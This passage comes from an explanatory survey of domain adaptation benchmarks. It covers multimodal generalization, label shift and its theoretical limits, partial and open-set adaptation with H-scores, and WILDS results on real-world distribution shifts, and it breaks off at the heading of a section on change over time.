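Their own benchmark, MMDG-Bench, repeats the exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including plain training. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, and chose among them using data from the training domains. The first two columns below cover recognizing actions from video and sound. HAC shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions.

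| Method | Kitchen videos | HAC | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% | 65.6% |
| MBCD | 64.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| MOOSA | 63.8% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Target-only | 71.1% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over plain training marginal. That is fair for sentiment, where the best method leads by one point, but not for motor faults, where it leads by eight. A bigger problem is that a method's rank changes with the task. MBCD is the best of the nine on the kitchen videos and the worst on motor faults, so someone monitoring motors would have been wrong to choose it by its kitchen score. MOOSA beats plain training in all four columns, which suggests that some of the progress is real.

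Clean test data also hid differences between the methods. When the researchers blurred the HAC videos, accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points and SimMMDG dropped from second place to seventh.

Large pretrained models used zero-shot don't require choosing training settings. On HAC, the largest CLIP model that Dong and colleagues tested scored 91.1% without training on the source domains, 20 points above the best specialized method. On the kitchen videos, the best pretrained model reached only 39.7%, 20 points below plain training.

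## Changed class proportions and unknown classes

Nearly all the suites described so far use the same classes in source and target, and in most of them each class makes up roughly the same share of both domains. A new user's data may break both assumptions. Researchers can test both cases without collecting new data, by discarding target images until the class proportions change or by removing whole classes from one domain.

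### A limit on aligned features

DANN and its relatives try to give the source and target features the same distribution. When the class proportions differ, this goal conflicts with accuracy. Suppose a method aligns the features perfectly. A classifier that sees only those features then labels the same share $q$ of examples negative in both domains. If the true share of negatives in a domain is $\pi$, the classifier must be wrong on at least $|q-\pi|$ of its examples. Adding the two domains gives

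$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |q-\pi_S| + |q-\pi_T| \;\ge\; |\pi_S-\pi_T|$$

In the full Amazon data, Glorot and colleagues count 37.77% negative reviews for software and 8.33% for music. If a model labels the same share of reviews negative in both domains, its two error rates must sum to at least 29.4 percentage points. For example, with 10,000 reviews from each domain, a model that classifies every software review correctly labels 3,777 of them negative. It must then label 3,777 music reviews negative too, although only 833 are, so it makes at least 2,944 mistakes on music. A rule that calls every music review positive makes 833 mistakes.

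With more than two classes, the same argument gives a limit of half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general result for two classes that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\bigr)^2$$

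Here $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the features, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The inequality applies when the label distributions are further apart than the feature distributions. It holds even if each domain has its own feature extractor, as in ADDA. This generality makes the bound weaker. For software and music with perfectly aligned features, it gives only 4.7 points, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always the tightest bound.

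Both versions set a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors, so when class proportions differ, a model may still do well on the target if it does badly on the source. Weighting the source examples to match the target's class proportions before aligning the features removes the conflict. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach and aims for features that look the same across domains within each class, rather than overall. Another option is to leave the features unchanged and adjust the classifier's outputs for the target.

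Equal class proportions don't guarantee success either, because alignment can still swap the classes, as with the staplers and hole punches in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues construct a case where one classifier labels both domains correctly before alignment, but after it every classifier's error rates on the two domains sum to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to the different digit proportions. That is plausible, but the same curve would appear if alignment put digits in the wrong class, as it does in their example.

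### Correcting the proportions

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes a standard remedy for pure label shift, which is to estimate the target's class proportions and then reweight the trained classifier's outputs.

Counting predictions gives a biased estimate of the target class proportions because the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it labels 80% of the negatives and 10% of the positives as negative on held-out source reviews, and labels 17% of the target reviews as negative. If the true share of negatives in the target is $p$, then $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.17$, so $p$ is 10%.

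The second step multiplies each class probability by the ratio of its target share to its source share and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a classifier trained on software reviews might give a music review a 50% chance of being negative. The ratios are 8.33/37.77 for negative and 91.67/62.23 for positive, so the corrected chance is 13%.

This calculation assumes that each class looks the same in both domains. If the classifier detects only 50% of the negatives in the target because the words are unfamiliar, the same 17% corresponds to a true share of 17.5% rather than 10%.

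### RLSbench

Real shifts seldom change only the class proportions. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where the treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus changed along with the share of positive cases. The benchmark therefore combines changed proportions with the usual differences between domains.

The benchmark starts from 56 source-target pairs in 14 datasets, which include Office-Home, DomainNet, VisDA, satellite images, online comments and hospital records. For each target, it draws new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original proportions, then resamples the target to match. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how much the proportions change, from 10 (mildest) to 0.5 (most severe). The source is left unchanged, on the grounds that a developer can curate the training data but not the data a model receives in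 use. With four values of $\alpha$, an unchanged version and two random seeds, the benchmark has 560 pairs.

Garg and colleagues trained over 30,000 models. They chose the learning rate and stopping point by source accuracy, and took method-specific settings from earlier papers. On images, most methods beat the source-only model when the proportions changed little. At $\alpha = 0.5$, all of them except Noisy Student, which retrains a network on its own predicted labels, tended to do worse than the source-only model. SENTRY and the versions of DANN and CDAN that reweight the source often did worse too, although they were designed for changed proportions.

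They then added two corrections to each method:

1. Resample the source so that every class appears equally often.
2. Before each epoch, label the target examples with the current model and resample them so that every predicted class appears equally often.
3. Run an epoch of the adaptation method on the resampled data.
4. When training ends, estimate the target's proportions and reweight the outputs.

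Garg and colleagues report that the two corrections together often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions shifted greatly, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy over all levels of shift, before and after correction. FixMatch trains a model on its own confident predictions. The source-only model receives only the correction to its outputs.

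| Method | All 11 image datasets | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9% → 69.0% | 59.4% → 57.9% | 53.4% → 52.1% |
| DANN | 70.9% → 71.8% | 66.1% → 65.3% | 69.7% → 73.2% |
| CDAN | 71.4% → 72.3% | 66.2% → 65.1% | 72.6% → 75.3% |
| FixMatch | 73.4% → 74.1% | 65.5% → 66.1% | 72.0% → 73.8% |
| TENT | 69.7% → 71.1% | 60.8% → 60.4% | 61.0% → 59.6% |

The average gains look small partly because they include the mild shifts, but the corrections also lowered accuracy in some cases. Reweighting made the source-only model less accurate on three of the eleven image datasets, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet, the three where source and target look most different. This is to be expected, because the estimate used for reweighting assumes that each class looks the same in source and target. Office-Home also has only about a dozen held-out target images per class from which to make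 the estimate. On satellite images, DANN scored 60.1% against 69.0% for the source-only model, and the corrections lowered DANN's score further, to 54.5%.

For toxicity detection in online comments, correcting for class proportions helped more than adaptation did. Reweighting alone raised the source-only model from 86.8% to 89.1%, while the best adaptation method without this correction reached 87.4%.

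### Removing and adding classes

Changing the proportions in the extreme means taking a class to zero. The field distinguishes the cases by which domain has classes of its own:

- **Partial adaptation**: the source has classes that the target lacks.
- **Open-set adaptation**: the target has classes that the source lacks, and the model should label their examples "unknown".
- **Open-partial adaptation**: each domain has classes that the other lacks.
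- **Universal adaptation**: the learner isn't told which of these cases holds, or whether the classes match.

*Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Lee, An and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard splits of the 65 classes in Office-Home and the 12 in VisDA.

| Setting | Suite | Shared | Source only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Office-Home | 25 | 40 | 0 |
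| Partial | VisDA | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Open-set | Office-Home | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Open-set | VisDA | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Open-partial | Office-Home | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Open-partial | VisDA | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The limit on aligned features is severe when the target lacks some of the source classes. If all classes in partial Office-Home were equally large, 40/65 of the source images would belong to classes absent from the target, so with perfect alignment the source and target errors would sum to at least 62 points. A class-balance loss like the one French and colleagues used for digits would do similar damage by pushing target images into the absent classes.

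### Scoring known and unknown classes

In the partial setting, ordinary accuracy still works. With unknown classes it doesn't. A model that labels every image "unknown" would get 77% of the images right in open-set Office-Home if the classes were equally large. Papers therefore report accuracy on the known classes, $a_k$, accuracy on the unknown ones, $a_u$, and their harmonic mean, the H-score:

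$$H = \frac{2\,a_k\,a_u}{a_k + a_u}$$

A model that labels every example unknown has an H-score of 0. A model with 70% accuracy on both known and unknown classes scores 70%, while one with 90% on known classes and 50% on unknown ones scores 64%.

Papers define $a_k$ differently. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) averages over the known classes, whereas Lee and colleagues average over images. All the unknown classes count as one, so a model gets full credit for labelling a lamp "unknown" even if it doesn't distinguish it from an unknown pencil. The H³-score adds a third term to the mean, which measures how well the model's groups of unknown images match their true classes.

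An H-score also depends on the threshold used to separate known from unknown examples. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) points out that a threshold set by hand doesn't carry over to an arbitrary target, and adds a measure that covers every threshold. It plots the share of known examples that the model accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown examples that it wrongly accepts.

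### Partial adaptation without target labels

Missing classes also mislead validators that reward a model for predicting every class. Salvador, Fatras and colleagues (2022), in *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods*, examined six partial adaptation methods and found that each method's original paper had used target accuracy to choose either settings or a checkpoint.

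They re-ran the six methods and a source-only model, all with a ResNet-50, on partial Office-Home and partial VisDA. They tuned each method on one transfer task per suite, then ran it on all tasks with three random seeds. The selection rules that work without target labels were source accuracy, prediction confidence, DEV and soft neighbourhood density. They also tried selecting by accuracy on 100 randomly drawn, labelled target images.

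The table shows the range over the four label-free rules, then the results with 100 labels and with oracle selection. PADA is a version of DANN that gives less weight to source classes the model seldom predicts on the target. BA3US adds source images to each target batch to stand in for the missing classes. JUMBOT and MPOT pair source with target examples to minimize the total mismatch, and can leave some examples unpaired.

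| Method | Office-Home: label-free | 100 labels | Oracle | VisDA: label-free | 100 labels | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.6–60.7% | 60.3% | 61.9% | 55.0–55.2% | 58.2% | 59.5% |
| PADA | 52.7–63.1% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 32.3–56.8% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| BA3US | 62.3–75.4% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 51.1–65.6% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| JUMBOT | 61.3–74.6% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 59.9–77.7% | 83.5% | 84.0% |
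| MPOT | 46.9–66.2% | 73.1% | 77.3% | 61.6–78.4% | 86.7% | 87.0% |

MPOT is the best method on both suites under oracle selection. On Office-Home, choosing its settings by density lowers its score by 30 points, to well below the source-only model, yet on VisDA density is the best label-free rule for it. Salvador and colleagues found only one combination that did reasonably well on both suites, JUMBOT with density, which was still 5 to 6 points below oracle selection. They needed the target labels to identify it.

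For three methods, these results exclude models whose source accuracy was below 90% of the source-only model's, because some training runs failed completely. Without this filter, selecting by density gave a BA3US model with 1.1% accuracy on the synthetic-to-real image task.

Results also vary with the random seed. PADA's accuracy on that task had a standard deviation of 8.4 points over three runs, even with oracle selection. MPOT's average on VisDA had a standard deviation of 5 points, so its three-point lead over JUMBOT there may be due to chance.

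Selecting a model with 100 labeled target images nearly matches oracle selection in most cases, and Salvador and colleagues recommend collecting these labels before anyone deploys such a model. They argue for using the labels for selection rather than training because 100 labels may mean fewer than two per class and the user doesn't know how many classes there are. But the labels would also largely show which classes are absent from the target. If the 25 target classes were equally common, a random sample of 100 images would on average miss fewer than one of them. A user could then remove almost all the absent classes from the classifier, and a fair comparison would include that simple step.

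### Where to draw the line

Most open-set and universal methods reject a target example when a score, such as the model's confidence, falls below a threshold. In *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) explain that this is fragile because it assumes that an unknown class differs more from the known classes than examples of one known class differ from each other. If mugs are a known class and buckets are not, a photograph of a bucket may still look more like a photograph of a mug than a sketch of a mug does. Ren and colleagues argue that the assumption usually holds only among close neighbours, and they build their method on comparisons between them.

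Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) found in *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* that the choice of threshold matters for recordings from body-worn sensors and for brain signals during sleep, although it has often seemed harmless on photographs. With a small network on the sensor data, the H-score of the GLC method rose slowly as the threshold went from 0.3 to 0.9, then dropped abruptly to zero. The best threshold also differed between transfer tasks in the same dataset.

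They tuned the fixed thresholds on a few labelled transfer tasks and tested them on others. They then replaced each one with a threshold computed from the unlabelled target data by splitting the model's confidence values into high and low groups. This usually raised the H-score, in the most extreme case from 8.5% to 59.6%, but lowered it by up to 15 points in a few combinations. Even so, no source-free method exceeded 50% on the sleep data.

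### Universal adaptation with pretrained models

Stronger backbones shrink the gains from adaptation here, as they do with matching classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* (Deng and Jia, 2023) compared methods in the open-partial setting on Office-31, Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet. With a ResNet-50, the source-only model had an average H-score of 47.6%, and UniOT, the best of three adaptation methods, had 66.4%. With DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabeled images, the scores were 74.6% and 75.8%.

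Universal methods are supposed to work whichever classes are missing. Lee and colleagues tested this with CLIP as the backbone. The table gives H-scores on Office-Home for the first two settings and accuracy for the other two, which have no unknown classes. Deng and Jia's CLIP distillation trains a classifier to reproduce CLIP's predictions on the target.

| Method | Open-partial | Open-set | Partial | Same classes |
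|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 79.1% | 76.5% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
| UniOT | 86.3% | 81.8% | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| CLIP distillation | 84.7% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.4% | 85.3% | 81.8% |

UniOT beats the source-only model by 7 points when both domains have classes of their own, but trails it by 20 points when only the source does. A paper that reported only the first setting would make UniOT look like a clear improvement. UniOT and two other established methods all score below the source-only model on average across four suites and four settings.

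The threshold probably explains much of the low accuracy in the last two columns, because a model that can label images "unknown" will also reject some images of known classes. In Deng and Jia's tests with DINOv2, the source-only model scored 64.4% on partial Office-Home with its usual threshold and 81.8% on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

Lee and colleagues avoid the threshold by looking for the names of the unknown classes:

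1. Ask BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, to name the object in each target image.
2. Remove names that a dictionary lists as synonyms of source classes.
3. Use CLIP to compare the remaining names and the source classes with the image. Keep a name as new only if no source class fits about as well.
4. Discard names that are rare across the target.
5. Classify each image among the source classes and the new names, and count any new name as "unknown". Then train further on the most confident predictions.

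The reported difficulties involve words more than images. BLIP labeled one monitor "Panasonic", and "bag" isn't a dictionary synonym of "backpack", although the two are effectively the same class in Office-31. The method works very well on household objects, which have common names and appear in many captioned photographs. It is much less useful for sensor recordings, which have no such vocabulary.

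*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark suite that redraws photographs in 20 artistic and natural styles and uses 25 transfer tasks for each of five datasets. Compared with existing suites, it reduced the standard error of a method's average score by 73% when the source and target had the same classes, but by only 28% in the universal setting. It ranks methods more precisely, but its styles are artificial, so its results provide little evidence about natural shifts. *GMM-COMET* (2026) adapts one model to a series of targets, where errors can accumulate from one target to the next.

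In all these settings, somebody removed the classes deliberately and the target labels record what each image shows, which may not be true of real data. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studies groups of patients whose tumours were not all classified under the same standard. A subtype in one group's labels may be missing from another's, even if some patients in that second group have such tumours. The methods tested for estimating proportions and detecting mismatched classes did not reveal this. The researchers conclude that correcting the problem requires documentation of how each group was labelled, because the data alone are not enough.

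## WILDS and other shifts recorded in real use

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts come from differences in where, when and from whom the data were gathered, whereas researchers made most of the shifts described so far by pairing datasets or discarding classes. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues adapted the ten datasets with experts in each field and kept those on which a standard model did much worse after the shift.

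The original WILDS experiments use no target data in training, so they test domain generalization. A later extension adds unlabelled data. The source data usually cover many domains instead of one. For example, the wildlife dataset has 243 training cameras, and each photograph is tagged with its camera's number, so a method can look for features that stay the same across cameras.

### Domains, metrics and validation

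Some WILDS datasets test a model on new domains, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. Others test it on groups that appear in training, often as small minorities, and report the lowest group score. Several combine the two. The table shows six of the ten datasets, with results for ordinary training on the source labels.

| Dataset | Domains | Metric | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
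| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue) | 5 hospitals | accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam (animal species) | 323 cameras | macro F1 | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | 16 years, 5 regions | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellites) | 23 countries, urban and rural | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | mentions of 8 demographic identities | accuracy on the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
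| Amazon (star ratings) | 3,920 reviewers | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |

The scores in the "without shift" column were measured in different ways. Koh and colleagues point out that a model can score lower on the target just because the target is harder. In their wheat dataset, for instance, some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes individual heads difficult to pick out even for a model trained there. To control for this where they could, they moved some target data into the training set, kept the training set about the same size and tested on the rest of the target data. FMoW and PovertyMap use this comparison. For CivilComments and Amazon, the column gives only the average over all test examples, so the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between groups.

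WILDS also specifies how researchers choose hyperparameters. Most of its datasets include a labelled validation set from domains used in neither training nor testing. For example, researchers might train a model on data from three hospitals, validate it on a fourth and test it on a fifth. This avoids oracle selection and the weaknesses of label-free validators, but it requires labels from an extra domain, which a developer with only one source and one target would not have.

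### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small images from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to classify whether the central part of each image contains any tumour. The hospitals stain their slides differently, which earlier work identified as the main source of variation between hospitals.

Accuracy is 93.2% on held-out images from the three training hospitals, 84.9% on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its images looked the most different from the others, so accuracy at a typical new hospital would probably be higher than 70.3%.

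Accuracy on the test hospital also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the validation hospital did not reliably identify the good runs, and it could also favor the worse method. CORAL, which matches features across domains, scored higher than ordinary training on the validation hospital (86.2% to 84.9%) but lower on the test hospital (59.5% to 70.3%).

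To check whether the ten test slides were simply harder, the researchers added one of them to the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the shift causes much of the drop. For a hospital that wants to use such a model, having a pathologist label a single slide could help more than a better training method.

### Wildlife cameras

iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in several countries. There are 182 classes, one of which is "empty", for frames without an animal. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, 243 to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. With so many cameras, the training and test sets should be about equally difficult.

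WILDS scores models on iWildCam, its camera-trap dataset, by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. Moving to new cameras lowers macro F1 from 47.0% to 31.0%, but average accuracy only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of all frames are empty, so a model that recognizes empty frames and common animals keeps a high average accuracy even if it misses the rare species that conservationists most need to count.

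Each camera has a fixed background and its own set of frequently seen animals, so a model can learn to associate a species with a place. The class proportions also change from camera to camera, but correcting for unequal classes by giving each one equal weight in training lowered macro F1 on new cameras from 31.0% to 26.2%.

The labels contain errors too. Cameras take photographs in bursts, and some ecologists label every photograph in a burst with the same animal, even those taken after it has left the frame. These errors limit the score a model can reach, but they affect old and new cameras alike, so they cannot explain the gap between them.

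### Amazon reviews by new reviewers

The WILDS version of the Amazon reviews uses reviewers as domains, whereas the four-category benchmark uses product types. In WILDS, the model predicts one to five stars instead of positive or negative, and the classes are not artificially balanced. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set has 75 reviews by each of 1,334 others.

DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, averages 71.9% on the test reviewers, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. At the 10th percentile of reviewers, it is 53.8%. With 75 reviews each, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4% even if every reviewer were equally easy, so about 12 points of the shortfall there are not due to chance.

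Most of this shortfall remains when the model is tested on further reviews by people in the training set. On those reviews, it averages 74.7% and scores 57.3% at the 10th percentile. Accuracy is about three points lower for new reviewers, while the gap between the average reviewer and the 10th percentile is over 17 points in both cases. Koh and colleagues suggest that some people write reviews that give little indication of their star ratings. Adaptation methods can't recover a rating that the text doesn't convey. For example, one training review praises the material of a pair of shoes, complains that the colour fades very quickly, and gives five stars.

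The researchers also tried splitting the Amazon reviews by product category and by time, and found only modest drops for many of these shifts.

### Adding unlabelled data

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged. For six datasets, they adapted models on unlabelled data from the target domains. These examples are separate from the test examples, so the evaluation is not transductive. They had no unlabelled target data for iWildCam and CivilComments, so they used extra domains, such as 3,215 other cameras for iWildCam.

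They tested three families of methods:

- CORAL and DANN make source and target features alike.
- Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student train a model on its own predictions. FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered image, trains on a heavily altered copy and renews the labels in every batch. Noisy Student finishes training one model, fixes its labels and then trains the next model on them.
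- SwAV (for images) and word restoration (for text) pretrain the model on the unlabelled data before it sees any source labels.

Ten random settings were tried for each method on each dataset, and the one that performed best on the labelled validation domains was chosen. Methods that use unlabelled data during training were given about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but the pretraining step was not tuned.

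The table gives target scores in each dataset's official metric. The "Pretraining" column shows results for SwAV on images and word restoration on the two text datasets. "All labels" shows ordinary training that also uses the true labels of the unlabelled data. The last row is a check on DomainNet's photograph-to-sketch transfer task.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining | All labels |
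|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Wheat heads | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – | – |
| Molecules | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – | – |
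| CivilComments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| DomainNet | 35.9 | 33.6 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 | 38.2 | – |

Adaptation clearly helped on only two of the eight datasets, the tissue slides and the satellite images of land use, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. DANN did not beat ordinary training on any WILDS dataset, and on the tissue slides it was almost 14 points worse. Even Noisy Student's 4.7-point lead on the slides needs some caution, because the results of ordinary training vary so much between runs that the lead is only about two standard errors.

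SwAV's gain of 9.4 points on the slides is much more reliable, but it may not all come from adaptation. The slide models started from random weights, so SwAV gave its model a pretraining stage that the ordinary model lacked. Pretraining on unlabelled slides from only the three source hospitals would show how much of the gain depends on using slides from the target hospital.

### Why unlabelled data helped so little

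One possible explanation is faulty code, so Sagawa and colleagues tested the methods on DomainNet. All except CORAL beat ordinary training there, FixMatch by 14 points, which suggests the implementations are sound.

The researchers also measured the effect of data augmentation alone. On the tissue slides, random changes to the images raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%. Some of those changes alter the colours, which imitates differences in staining. SwAV scored 20.6 points higher than unaugmented training, but augmentation alone, which needs no unlabelled data, accounts for 11.2 of those points. Augmentation added only one or two points on the satellite images and wildlife cameras and nothing on PovertyMap. The researchers used no augmentation for wheat heads, text or molecules, which rules out FixMatch and SwAV on those datasets and weakens Noisy Student.

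The "All labels" column shows how much accuracy could improve if the unlabelled data had true labels. On FMoW, true labels raise worst-region accuracy by 23.9 points, while Noisy Student raises it by 3, about 13% of that gain. The unlabelled images are clearly relevant to the task, but the methods make little use of them. On Amazon, true labels add only 2.2 points, so even a method that guessed every label correctly would gain little. Using the labels of 2.9 million reviews by other people instead gave 54.7%, half a point above ordinary training.

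The researchers have not tested their other explanations. They suspect FixMatch does badly because it starts training on its own labels before they are accurate, while Noisy Student waits until a model is fully trained. This fits the results on the slides and satellite images, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The researchers also suggest that word restoration failed because BERT's original training text already resembled online comments and product reviews. UDALM's gains on the four-category Amazon benchmark are some evidence against this, though UDALM also kept restoring words during fine-tuning.

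### Do gains on older suites carry over?

The same group ran the same six methods on DomainNet and on WILDS data, so the results can be compared directly. FixMatch was by far the best on DomainNet but did worse than ordinary training on both the tissue slides and the satellite images. SwAV ranked fourth of the six on DomainNet but first on the slides.

The methods' ranking on DomainNet is almost uncorrelated with their ranking on the slides (rank correlation 0.09) and the satellite images (0.03). For the wildlife cameras the correlation is 0.77, but no method beat ordinary training on them, and with only six methods a correlation of this size could still be due to chance.

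The comparison has an important flaw, because Sagawa and colleagues chose settings differently on the two benchmarks. On DomainNet they followed common practice and used the labels of the target training images, while on WILDS they used other domains. Some of FixMatch's advantage on DomainNet may therefore come from choosing settings with target labels, known as oracle selection. Rerunning DomainNet with a third image style for validation would settle this. The study also covers only one of DomainNet's transfer tasks.

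Adaptation lowered accuracy on Asian scenes in tests by Kalluri and colleagues, and DANN lowered accuracy on brain signals in SKADA-Bench. The evidence so far suggests that an accuracy gain from adapting between photographs and drawings is a poor reason to expect a gain between hospitals or regions.

### Weaknesses of WILDS

WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops and left out several realistic shifts that had little effect. For example, they found no substantial drop across locations, weather or times of day when a model had to list the kinds of object in driving images.

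WILDS left out a dataset of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations, but training a model specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not reduce the differences. The data for those groups were probably noisier, perhaps because of biased policing. WILDS has no equivalent check for CivilComments or Amazon, so noisier data for some groups may also explain part of the large gaps in those datasets.

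Baseline scores differ between papers here, as they do on the older suites. Ordinary training scored 70.3% on the tissue slides in the first paper and 82.0% in the second, an increase due mainly to augmentation. On CivilComments it rose from 56.0% to 66.6%, and the later version used balanced classes. A new method that scored 75% on the slides would be about five points above the first paper's baseline and seven below the second's.

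The datasets are also unrealistic in some ways. The tissue images are half tumour and half normal in every hospital, so the task has no label shift, although real proportions vary. The researchers created the "unlabelled" Amazon reviews by hiding their star ratings, and acknowledge that such ratings are always available in practice.

Mussard and colleagues make a different criticism, that researchers cannot control natural shifts. When a model fails at a new hospital, the stain, the scanner and the patients have all changed, and WILDS offers no way to vary one at a time. This is the argument for artificial suites such as their own, which researchers can use to identify the cause of a failure but not to measure how common that cause is in real use.

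### Confidence and abstention

The official metrics for the slides, cameras and reviews depend only on final predictions, so a model can be badly overconfident without lowering its score. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Models often lose this calibration after a shift, and users can't detect this without target labels.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, try to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled shifted data by using CLIP's predictions alongside the model's own. CLIP's raw similarity scores, read as probabilities, are almost uniform over the classes even when its top choice is correct, so the method first rescales them to match the tested model's confidence as closely as possible. It then blends the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident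 one, and counts how often the model's agreement with the blend passes a threshold set using labelled source data.

Across models and datasets that include FMoW, the estimated error rate was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method. An error of this size matters in practice, because a model estimated to be 90% accurate could easily be 84% accurate.

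A model can also abstain and pass doubtful cases to a person, but after a large drop in accuracy it has to pass on many more. Suppose a laboratory wants 95% accuracy on the tissue images that the model classifies alone. At the training hospitals, where accuracy is 93.2%, the model could meet the target by passing on 2% of images, if it would have misclassified all of them. At the test hospital, where accuracy is 70.3%, it would have to pass on at least 26%. A real model can't identify its errors perfectly, so it would need to pass on more.

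The confidence level below which a model should abstain may not carry over either, just as the best threshold for rejecting unknown classes differed between transfer tasks in the recordings from body-worn sensors.

### The worst group

CivilComments is the clearest example of a high average hiding low accuracy on some groups. The model classifies comments as toxic or non-toxic, and researchers measure its accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. A model trained in the ordinary way is 92.2% accurate on average, but only 56.0% accurate on the worst of these groups.

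Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.0%. CORAL and IRM, two methods for finding stable features, reached about 66%, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their code sampling more examples from small groups. This sampling is much simpler than matching features, and it seems to account for most of the improvement here.

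Worst-group accuracy is hard to measure because the worst group may be small. Its standard deviation between runs was 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for average accuracy. With many groups, a single group that scores badly by chance can determine which settings a researcher chooses. Mussard and colleagues built an artificial suite with up to 400 combinations of subject and style per dataset. In its fairness tests, having more groups changed the ranking of methods. When there were many groups, choosing settings by the accuracy of several of the worst groups, instead of one, gave better final worst-group accuracy.

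A small drop in performance after a shift isn't enough to call a model reliable. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where road users will go, after removing irrelevant vehicles and people from the most crowded scenes. The error in final position grew by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, for a naive model that ignored the map and all other traffic. For AutoBot, a proper prediction model, it grew by 27%, but only from 2.6 to 3.3 metres, so AutoBot was still far more useful.

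### Change over time

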